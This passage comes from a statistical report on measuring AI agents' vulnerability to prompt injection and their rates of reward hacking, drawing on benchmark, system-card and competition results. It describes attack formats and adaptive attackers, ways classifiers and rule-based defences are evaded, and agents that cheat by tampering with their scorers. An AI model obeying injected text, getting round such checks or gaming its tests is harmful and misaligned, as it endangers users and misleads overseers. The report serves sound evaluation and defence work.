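A gap larger than its margin is unlikely to be chance alone. Checking whether two published intervals overlap is not a reliable way to judge a gap. In the GPT-6 Astra row, for example, the interval overlaps Carbon's slightly, but the gap would exceed the margin if the runs were independent. With the allowance for repetition, Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck, its lead over Fable 5.2 is borderline, and its lead over Muse Wonder is still unlikely to be chance alone.

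Carbon's five successes might all come from one case that succeeded every time or from five cases that succeeded once each, and these would mean quite different things for a buyer. Lower down, ten models score between 30.0% and 39.0%, and no two of them can be clearly separated even if every run counts as a separate observation. Grok 4.5, among the bottom models at 91.4%, is far more vulnerable than any model in the top half by any method of calculation. Since all the models faced the same attacks, a paired analysis of the results for each case could probably settle some of the closer comparisons.

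### Gaps in Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. The test involves no attacker, but the same statistics apply. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

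OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, followed by other OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

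Each of the 25 scenarios contributes up to four percentage points to the average. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as Astra. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score about the same as Fable 5.2's 4.1%. Writing one scenario differently could therefore close the gap between the two models.

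The tracker's front page gives these rates without intervals, but the averages alone are enough for a cautious estimate of the uncertainty. For a given average, scenario scores vary most if a model always cheats in some scenarios and never in others, which sets an upper limit on each model's standard error. The table uses this limit and treats the models as separate samples. Its last column assumes that all scenarios in the same environment have the same result, which leaves only 11 independent units.

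| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin, 25 units | Margin, 11 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | ±8.5 | ±12.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 | ±11.2 | ±16.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17.8 | ±15.6 | ±23.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 | 42.9 | ±22.3 | ±33.6 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | ±27.3 | ±41.1 |

The margins are rough, especially for rates near zero, and results for each scenario would probably narrow them. Even so, the gap between the models at 8% or below and the two above 50% remains under even the harshest assumption in the table. Astra's lead over Hydrogen is probably real, but that conclusion depends on scenarios in the same environment being at least partly independent. The order of Astra, Sol, Fable 5.2 and Neon could change with a new set of 25 scenarios, and so could the order of the bottom two.

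## Results by category

Splitting the result into categories shows what kinds of work the failures came from, which even a precise overall rate does not show. However, each split leaves fewer runs per category and gives the tester more chances to mistake luck for a pattern.

### Choosing the splits

Each of the usual splits helps with a different decision, shown here for Marta's assistant.

| Split | Possible categories | Decision it informs |
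|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | Email, browser, shop accounts | Which jobs to give the assistant |
| How the attack arrives | Marta's chat, incoming email, shared file, web page | Which content to filter |
| Type of attack | Plain request, false authority, instructions spread over several messages | What developers should train against |
| Attacker's goal | Steal data, send money, delete files | Which actions need Marta's approval |
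| Severity | Nuisance, recoverable loss, permanent loss | Which failures should stop a launch |

Using all five splits at once would produce 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations, so a test with 600 runs would average fewer than two runs per combination. The tester should pick one or two splits relevant to the decision and treat the others as exploratory.

Before the first run, the tester writes down the categories, the rule for assigning scenarios to them, the minimum size for a category to get its own percentage, and the weights for any combined rate. A label must describe the scenario, not what happened in it. "Attacks that the agent noticed" is a bad category because an agent that notices an attack usually resists it, so few attacks in the category will succeed however vulnerable the agent is. The tester also needs to assign severity labels before the first run, because testers are tempted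 to call a harm minor after the agent has caused it.

### One model, six attack formats

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, used language models to generate test environments in many different domains and to find places in them where an attacker could plant text. The resulting benchmark, ToolHazard-Bench, has 28 environments, 512 tools and 87 tasks that take about 16 steps on average. Each task comes with attacks in six formats, which differ in how the planted text presents the harmful instruction. These are the attack success rates for two generations of models from OpenAI and Google, with a simple average of the six formats added:

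| Attack format | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 1.18% | 1.18% | 4.71% | 3.53% |
| Important template | 70.63% | 51.49% | 56.06% | 23.06% |
| Multi-turn | 58.00% | 33.43% | 46.51% | 24.19% |
| Decision hijacking | 50.14% | 44.82% | 43.17% | 36.28% |
| Reasoning criteria | 30.41% | 44.96% | 32.71% | 63.20% |
| Tool selection | 75.57% | 59.14% | 65.85% | 32.56% |
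| Average | 47.7% | 39.2% | 41.5% | 30.5% |

(A program scores each run by the share of the attack's conditions that the final state meets, so a half-finished attack can count as half a success.)

GPT-5's rate ranges from 1.18% to 59.14%. The lowest figure is for the basic combined format, which earlier benchmarks also used, so a tester using only that format would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune.

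Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest average of the four, but its 63.20% on the reasoning criteria format is the highest of the seven models in the study. Without that format, Gemini's average would have been 23.9% against GPT-5's 38.0%, and the benchmark would have missed Gemini's worst weakness.

Mou and colleagues observe that newer models generally had lower attack success rates than their predecessors, and the averages support this. But on reasoning criteria, both newer models had higher rates. Judging by the printed rates, each format had about 85 runs. If those runs were independent, the margin on each change would be about ±14 points, and allowing for tasks that share an environment could widen it to about ±20. Gemini's 30-point rise exceeds both margins, but GPT-5's 15-point rise is within the wider one and could be due to chance. Google would have missed the Gemini regression if it had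 tracked only the average.

Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B had the lowest average attack success rate in the study, about 27%, which Mou and colleagues attribute to its weakness at following instructions. It also completed only 34% to 41% of the users' tasks under attack.

Utility should also be split by attack category. GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of user tasks without an attack and 74.1% under tool selection attacks, but only 41.3% under multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate barely changed under multi-turn attacks, from 82.8% to 82.7%. Multi-turn attacks would therefore disrupt GPT-4.1's users even when the attacker's goal failed.

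An attack's success rate also depends on its position. Using only the tool selection format, Mou and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the agent met them early in the task and when they were near the end of a tool's response. Attacks also succeeded more often in free-form text than in JSON or YAML, which label each piece of data. Two suites can therefore use the same attack format and get different rates because the text is planted in different places. A tester who splits results by position should use the planned position, because the step at which an agent reads the text depends on the route it takes.

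### Where the agent works

Differences between working environments can be just as large. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) covers coding, browsing, and computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen. With safeguards and extended thinking on, no coding attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In computer use, 8.0% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers broke 50.0% of scenarios within 200 attempts. With standard thinking instead of extended thinking, attackers broke 5.0% of the coding scenarios.

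Which environment was safer depended on the kind of attack. When the user was the attacker, Sonnet 4.6 refused 99.38% of malicious computer-use requests but only 79.34% of malicious requests in a test using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, without protective instructions. It refused all 150 malicious coding requests in an older test set. A company choosing where to deploy the model would need results for each combination of environment and attacker.

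The weakest environment also changes from model to model. For Sonnet 4.6, it was computer use. In the more recent results described above, Claude Opus 5 without safeguards was weakest in the browser, and Claude Fable 5.1 did far worse in coding than in computer use, although an older model answered most of the coding requests. The attacks also changed between these tests, so the figures don't show that later models became worse at coding. Still, a buyer can't assume a new model will be weak in the same environment as the old one.

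Results in the same category can also come from different tests. In its own card, Sonnet 4.6 had a browser attack success rate of 0.24% of attempts across 389 scenarios, with extended thinking and no safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives 50.7% for the same model, about 200 times as high, in a newer test with 129 environments, also with thinking on and safeguards off. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a third browser test, in which Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.41% without safeguards and Mythos Preview had one success in 148 (0.68%). Comparing Mythos Preview's 0.68% with Sonnet 4.6's 0.24% from the first test would wrongly suggest that Sonnet 4.6 is the more resistant model.

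Some developers don't publish attack success rates by the environment in which the agent worked. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included prompt injection scores but not this breakdown.

### How the attack arrives

GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, for pass rates of 99.95% and 96.23%. The pass rates differ by less than four percentage points, but indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic also gives indirect failure rates for the two smaller models in the family, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so Sol, the flagship, had the highest rate of the three.

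Progress against direct injections can draw attention away from indirect ones. The Decoder reports that Sol failed on direct injections one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. If Sol's 0.05% failure rate comes from the same test, the earlier model failed about 0.3% of the time, so two or three fewer direct attacks in every thousand now succeed. About 38 in every thousand indirect attacks would still succeed.

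The "indirect" category combines different attack routes. The security vendor NeuralTrust cites robustness scores from OpenAI's June card of 1.000 for attacks through connectors and 0.910 for attacks through function calls, the requests a model makes to its tools. Those scores imply failure rates of about 0% and 9.0%. The function-call attacks may simply have been harder to resist, but averaging the two rates would give 4.5%, which isn't accurate for either route.

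Harmful instructions can also come from the user, and a model can get better at resisting injections while getting worse at refusing these. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports similar or better results on every injection test. But in the malicious-use tests, which were run without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused harmful requests less often than any other model evaluated. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, which suggests that it was more willing to help with security requests of both kinds. A company that trusts its staff but receives email from strangers might prefer Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, while one that offers an agent to the public might not.

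### How the mix can reverse a ranking

Overall rates can even rank two agents in the wrong order. In this invented example, each agent faced 1,000 attacks:

| | Coding | Browsing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| Agent B | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 80 of 500 (16.0%) | 83 of 1,000 (8.3%) |

Agent B has a lower attack success rate than Agent A in both coding and browsing, yet its overall rate is almost three times as high. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because attacks on both agents succeed much more often in browsing than in coding, and half of the attacks on B came during browsing, compared with a tenth of those on A.

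Giving both agents the same mix removes the reversal. With A's mix, B's rate would be 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 16.0% = 2.1%, below A's 2.9%. With B's mix, A's rate would be 0.5 × 1.0% + 0.5 × 20.0% = 10.5%, above B's 8.3%. B's rate would also be lower with any other shared mix, because it is lower in both categories.

A confidence interval does not reveal the problem. The overall gap is 5.4 points, with a margin of about ±2.0 if the attacks were independent, so A appears clearly safer. Within the categories, B leads by 0.4 points in coding (±0.9) and 4 points in browsing (±8.5), but either lead could be due to chance. These data give no reason to think A is safer, and they are too few to show that B is.

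Unequal mixes of categories can easily arise by accident. Participants in a public competition choose which agents and scenarios to attack. Two companies may each test their own agent on their own suite. Even a shared suite can become unbalanced, because an agent that often gets stuck while browsing never reaches some of the planted attacks, and the tester rightly excludes those runs. After exclusions, the tester should compare the number of valid runs in each category and apply the same weights to both agents.

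### Choosing the weights

The tester can combine the category rates in several ways. The third row below assumes 80% of the attacks an agent will face arrive during coding and 20% during browsing. The last row keeps that split and adds a cost of $10,000 for each successful coding attack and $1,000 for each successful browsing attack.

| Weights | Agent A | Agent B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
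| Attempts made on each agent | 2.9% | 8.3% | Depends on the tester's choices and can reverse the ranking |
| Equal | 10.5% | 8.3% | Changes if the tester divides a category in two |
| Expected use | 4.8% | 3.7% | Needs a forecast of where attacks will come from |
| Expected use and severity | $120,000 per 1,000 attacks | $80,000 per 1,000 attacks | Needs a price for each kind of harm |

An average weighted by attempts describes the runs that took place. It is acceptable when every agent received the same mix of categories and the tester chose that mix deliberately. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate after the fact, but the average then depends on how finely the tester divided the categories. If the tester had split browsing into shopping and research, browsing would make up two-thirds of the average instead of half.

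Weights based on expected use are usually best for a buyer who knows what the agent will do, as long as use is measured by exposure to attacks rather than by working time. An agent may spend 80% of its time on a company's private code, where outsiders can't write anything, and face nearly all of its attacks in the other 20%.

Severity is harder to handle because the result is an expected loss, not a share of attacks. Some testers might prefer to keep a percentage by turning the costs into weights. In the example, coding would then carry about 98% of the weight, and the rates would fall to 1.5% for A and 1.0% for B. They would fall because both agents do well in coding, the severe category, so a reader could mistake a stricter measure for a better result. Reporting the expected loss, or a separate rate for each level of severity, is clearer.

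The best weights also depend on who controls the mix. Marta can forecast how much her assistant will browse because she decides that herself, but the attacker chooses the type of attack. In ToolHazard-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a lower average attack success rate than GPT-5 when all six formats are weighted equally. GPT-5 becomes the safer choice if the reasoning criteria format makes up more than about 44% of attacks and the rest are split equally among the other five formats. An attacker who knew each model's weakest format would succeed 63.20% of the time against Gemini and 59.14% against GPT-5, a difference well within chance. For attack formats, the highest success rate is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

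### Small categories and false alarms

There is a good statistical case against splitting results by category at all. Small categories produce unstable percentages, and a tester who looks through enough categories will find an alarming result by chance.

Computer-use results can be unstable, as those for Sonnet 4.6 show. Within 200 attempts, attackers broke 42.9% of scenarios without safeguards and 50.0% with them. These percentages match a test with 14 scenarios, so the difference is one scenario, six against seven. For single attempts, the attack success rate was lower with safeguards, at 8.0% compared with 12.0% without them.

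Chance alone can make an agent look weaker in some categories than in others. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of success, whatever its category, and a tester makes 30 independent attempts in each of 20 categories. There is a 78% chance that at least one category will show a success rate of 20% or more, and a 58% chance that at least one will show no successes. The tester could easily report that the agent was weak at calendars and immune in spreadsheets when it was equally vulnerable in both.

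Choosing a few categories in advance limits the number of comparisons, and the corrections for multiple comparisons described earlier remove most of the remaining risk of false positives. A surprising result from an exploratory split needs a new test. If calendar attacks look unusually successful, the tester should write and run new calendar scenarios, because the original runs will always fit a pattern that was found in them.

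Setting a minimum number of scenarios per category keeps the least stable percentages out of the report. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent scenarios, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/*n*. A category therefore needs at least 30 scenarios with no successful attacks to support a claim that the true rate is below 10%, and 60 to support a claim that it is below 5%. The tester can merge smaller categories by a rule written in advance, or give only their counts. The report should still describe individual failures in these categories, such as a run in which the assistant sent customer records to a stranger in one of only four file-sharing scenarios.

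Partial pooling offers a compromise between trusting a small category's own rate and replacing it with the overall rate. It moves each category's rate towards the overall one, and moves small categories further:

estimate = *w* × category rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate

*w* = *V*(between) / [*V*(between) + *V*(chance)]

Here *V*(between) is the variance of the true rates across categories, and *V*(chance) is the variance that chance adds to one category's rate. Suppose the overall rate is 10% and the true category rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, so *V*(between) is 25. With 20 independent attempts in a category, *V*(chance) is about 10 × 90 / 20 = 45, so *w* is 25/70, or 0.36. With 200 attempts, *V*(chance) is 4.5 and *w* is 0.85.

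| Result in the category | Raw rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 17.1% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 26.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 6.4% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 1.5% |

The Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues favoured for grouped questions works on the same principle and also gives an interval for each group. Pooling changes little when a category has plenty of data and the differences between categories are large. For example, pooling Gemini 3.1 Pro's six rates in ToolHazard-Bench, each based on about 85 runs, lowers the 63.20% on reasoning criteria only to about 61%, so the weakness is unlikely to be due to small numbers.

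Partial pooling assumes that the categories are similar enough for the rate in one to be evidence about the rate in another. That is reasonable for invoices, delivery notices and newsletters that all reach Marta's assistant by email. It is much less reasonable for coding and computer use, where Sonnet 4.6's rates within 200 attempts were 0% and 50%, and pooling them would make a known weakness look milder. With only two or three categories, *V*(between) is also poorly estimated, so the amount of pooling is close to a guess. Reports should therefore show the raw counts beside the pooled estimates, particularly for severe harms, where underestimating a real weakness is worse than investigating a false alarm.

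## Held-out prompts and attackers who adapt

A category's success rate helps predict the results of future attacks only if those attacks resemble the ones in the test. They become less similar over time because developers prepare their agents for attacks they have seen, and attackers change their methods when the old ones fail.

### How a suite wears out

Developers can train a model on a suite's attacks, sometimes by accident, because published attacks end up in the web text that models learn from. They can also leave the model unchanged and adjust a safeguard until it blocks everything in the suite. Testers sometimes share attack data with developers, as the organisers of the 2026 competition did.

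Sharing attacks makes users safer because developers can fix the weaknesses the attacks exploit, but it also changes what the suite measures. Suppose a suite has 200 attacks that each succeed on 8% of attempts. A tester who runs each one once expects 16 successes. If the developer receives 150 of the attacks and blocks them all, the tester expects four successes from the remaining 50, and the measured rate falls to 2%. But if the fix covers only those 150 attacks, someone who writes a new one still succeeds 8% of the time.

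A test suite can become less reliable with repeated use even if the developer never sees an attack. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a filter to a private test with 100 independent scenarios, and learns only each version's score. If every version has a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 53% chance that at least one will fail in no more than one scenario. If the developer ships that version and publishes its score, the published failure rate will be at most a fifth of the true rate, because the version was selected for a lucky result. The tester can prevent this by reserving a final set of scenarios that the developer may use only once.

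To find out whether a suite has worn out, the tester can collect new attacks in the same way as the old ones and run both sets on two models, one of which predates the suite's release. These rates are invented:

| Model | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Released before the suite | 10% | 15% |
| Released after the suite | 2% | 12% |

The newer model's attack success rate is four-fifths lower than the older model's on the old attacks (2% versus 10%) but only a fifth lower on the new ones (12% versus 15%), so most of its apparent progress doesn't carry over. Without the older model's results, the newer model's rise from 2% to 12% might only mean that the new attacks were harder to resist.

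### Wordings, families and environments

"Held-out" can describe very different tests. Suppose the company behind Marta's assistant built its filter using fake delivery notices that ask for the staff rota.

| What the tester holds out | Example | What a low attack success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | New delivery notices that use the same trick | The filter recognises the trick as well as the original sentences |
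| Attack families | Emails that pretend to carry orders from Marta's accountant | The filter also stops techniques it wasn't built for |
| Environments | A shared calendar or a supplier's website | The filter works with unfamiliar tools and data |

A new environment can still contain an old trick, so a tester who wants to know about both has to hold out both.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) give an example of how narrow a fix can be. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. In six of them, they tried adding a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Two of the six relied on forged authority, such as a false update to a paper's review scores. In those two, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 to zero. In a third scenario, where the defender had to protect a previous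 user's password, attackers succeeded 18 times in 45 both with and without the paragraph. A tester who held out only new wordings of forged authority would have reported a near-perfect defence and missed the 40% failure rate in the password scenario.

The same researchers held out whole scenarios in a public competition. Teams built attackers and defenders around a single open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, and practised on ten development scenarios. The organisers then scored them on 21 held-out scenarios, where attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 valid contests, or 19.6%. Attack success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points between defenders. The teams couldn't tune their defences to the scoring scenarios, so this spread reflects how well each defence worked on unfamiliar tasks.

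Held-out attacks can also show whether a repair works beyond the examples that prompted it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test of the classifier that replaces user approval in auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had not been given. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

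Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and held-out attacks together. That figure partly measures how well Anthropic fixed misses on attacks it already had. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks too, the two changes would leave it missing nearly 8% of them. Both sets came from one company's two-week project and may share techniques, so the result is better evidence about new examples than about new families of attack.

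### Secrecy and outside checking

The simplest protection is to keep the attacks secret. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. However, outsiders then can't check the scenarios or scoring for mistakes.

Jain and colleagues instead published their scenarios, scoring code and transcripts, and their results show why that helps. The conference abstract gave attack success rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4, while the full paper gives 7.9% and 9.5% from the same number of contests. The full paper also describes flaws in the checks. One check looks for a leaked email address but ignores text that resembles a refusal. Its refusal filter matches a word in the address itself, so the check can miss a real leak.

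When the researchers searched each defender's whole output for forbidden text, successful attacks rose from 25 to 48 in 315 contests against Opus 4.6, and from 30 to 34 against GPT-5.4, which reversed the order of the two models. The broader search isn't clearly better, because it also counts cases where the defender merely repeats the attacker's text. Because the benchmark is open, readers can see that the two measures disagree and decide for themselves, which they couldn't do if it were secret and they had only the ranking.

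The drawback is that any developer can now prepare for all 21 scenarios. This weakens the test less than publishing a list of attacks would, because the attacking model writes new text in every contest, but developers can still learn the tasks, planted secrets and success checks in advance.

Testers can get some of the benefits of both approaches:

- Third-party custody: an outside organisation writes the attacks, keeps them and runs the test, and an auditor can inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. Custody is incomplete if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the test sends every attack there. The contract should forbid the developer to keep or train on that traffic.
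- Refreshed items: the tester replaces part of the suite in each round and keeps enough old items to link the results over time. Public competitions can supply the replacements. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024.
- Delayed release: the tester publishes attacks after retiring them, once the affected companies have had time to fix the weaknesses. To prove that nobody altered the suite in the meantime, the tester can publish its cryptographic hash on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any edit to the file would change it.

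The scoring rules, the number of scenarios in each category and the results for each scenario reveal little, so a tester can usually publish them immediately. A public record of corrections also helps, such as the changelog Gray Swan keeps while inviting readers to report errors.

### What a fixed suite misses

Even a secret suite consists of attacks written before the test began. If Marta's assistant starts to forward the rota and then stops, the tester records a pass and moves on to the next email. A real attacker who could see how close the assistant came would rewrite the email and send it again.

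In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, described an early test of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for that agent, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some user tasks and measured the rate on others, so the increase didn't come from fitting an attack to particular tasks. Repeating the attacks also increased the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. The model is long out of date, but the exercise shows how far a fixed suite of attacks can understate what a few skilled people can do.

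Jain and colleagues measured the same gap on models from 2025 and 2026 and presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their attacker writes a text, gets the defender's response and the scorer's verdict, and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Three models each played both roles, and each pairing had five contests per scenario, for a total of 945.

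| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three. First-round results may also slightly understate what the attackers could do in a single round, because they knew they had more rounds and may have used the first one to probe. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the right-hand column doesn't show the maximum.

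More rounds give an attacker both more chances and more information. To separate the two, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios. Every attacker had 15 attempts, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with that history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the gap between 11 and zero is still far too large to be luck. In these scenarios, learning from failures helped attackers much more than retrying alone.

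In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds, and 17 of 54 when it kept the conversation. Marta's assistant may start afresh with each day's email, which would make the defender without memory the better model for it. But the attackers in this benchmark can see the defender's replies, an advantage that many real attackers lack, since an outsider usually wouldn't see what the assistant writes back.

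The result of an adaptive test also depends on which attacker is used. Across all defenders, Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Using several attackers can reveal weaknesses that a single attacker misses. With Gemini as the defender, the best single attacker succeeded in nine of the 21 scenarios and the three together succeeded in 12, although they also had three times as many contests.

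Once an attacker has found an attack that works, the tester can freeze it and run it again. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks, which succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the original target but only 11.8% against the other two models. Keeping attacks secret therefore doesn't remove the selection bias described earlier.

### A defence that held

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most with success rates above 90%. They suspected that these defences shared a weakness, because each relied on a model to resist or recognise hostile text. A defence called Progent instead checks every tool call against fixed rules about which tools and inputs the task allows. An attacker who fools the agent must still reach the goal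 through a permitted action.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on three of AgentDojo's environments, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as the agent. They ran each test three times. A language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them during a task, and it is the one component of Progent that an attacker might manipulate. The researchers therefore wrote an attack that disguises the harmful action as a routine step the user has already approved.

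| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of what it was, and the attack designed to defeat it did no better than the standard one, which counts in Progent's favour. But the drop from 4.2% with the standard attack to 2.6% with the adaptive one doesn't show that the adaptive attack was weaker. Those percentages match 17 and 13 successes, each in 336 runs on banking and Slack, and the adaptive attack did better in banking.

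This attacker was also much less persistent than the one in *Adaptive Adversaries*. The researchers knew how the defence worked, but they wrote a single template and didn't revise it after failures. They suggest that the polite disguise may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. Running the same template on the undefended agent would have tested that. If it succeeded far less often than the standard attack's 25.8%, its low success rate against Progent would be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

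Progent's protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't establish that they are. They identify the obvious next attack, which would reach its goal using only actions the rules already permit.

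### No successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code's auto mode has been through both kinds of test. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Part of the case for the change was a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections and withheld them from Anthropic. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or a fraudulent payment. The testers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't appear in the results, so none of the attacks were tuned to a reported model. They ran each scenario ten times on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current on 17 July.

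| System | Successful attacks | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, auto mode | 0 | 720 | 0.00% |
| Claude Fable 5, auto mode | 0 | 720 | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 | 720 | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 42 | 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 137 | 720 | 19.03% |

(Anthropic gives the Codex results as percentages, which correspond to these counts.)

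If all 720 attempts on Opus 5 were independent, the 95% upper bound on its attack success rate would be about 3/720, or 0.4%, which suits a question about reruns of these 72 attacks. For new scenarios of the same kind, each scenario counts only once, which gives

1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

so as many as 4% of similar scenarios could break within ten attempts without contradicting the result.

Even the 4% figure covers only scenarios that break within ten attempts. If one in ten similar scenarios were vulnerable, but each attempt to attack a vulnerable one succeeded only 5% of the time, a test of 72 scenarios with ten attempts each would still have about a 5% chance of finding no vulnerable scenarios.

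The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode can't have prevented more than about two attacks in this test, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The test had more room to show an effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Codex's Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

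Two other results in Anthropic's post measure the auto mode classifier more directly. The classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and would have allowed the other 11%.

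The comparison with Codex has limits too. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Both products ran with a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the protections in either company's own browser extension. The 42 successes could also have come from as few as five scenarios, which would be just too few to rule out chance on a paired test. Results for each scenario would show how many were involved.

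The day after the announcement, Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted to see more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### Three or four successes in five runs

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in which a request to summarise a web page led to the attacker's code running on the user's computer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports success rates of 60% to 80% for three variants, which Rehberger ran five times each. The exact counts come from Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. This report adds the intervals below for comparison.

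| Variant | Successes | Wilson 95% interval | Clopper–Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% |
| Second attack, one configuration | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% |
| Second attack, other configuration | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99% |

There are too few runs to tell whether the main attack works a quarter of the time or nearly always, or whether any variant is better than the others. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack, but not comprehensive. Even so, the lowest figure in the table, 15%, is about 35 times the 0.4% bound from the Trajectory Labs test, so chance can't explain the difference.

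Both results can be true because they estimate different quantities. Trajectory Labs measured how often 72 attacks, finished in advance and optimised against an older model, succeeded against Opus 5. Rehberger measured how often one attack succeeded after an expert had designed it for Opus 5 in auto mode. His attack wasn't among the 72. If it had been a seventy-third scenario and worked 60% to 80% of the time, ten attempts would have added six to eight successes. The overall attack success rate would have been about 1%, so the headline pass rate could still have been 99% even though one known attack usually defeats the system.

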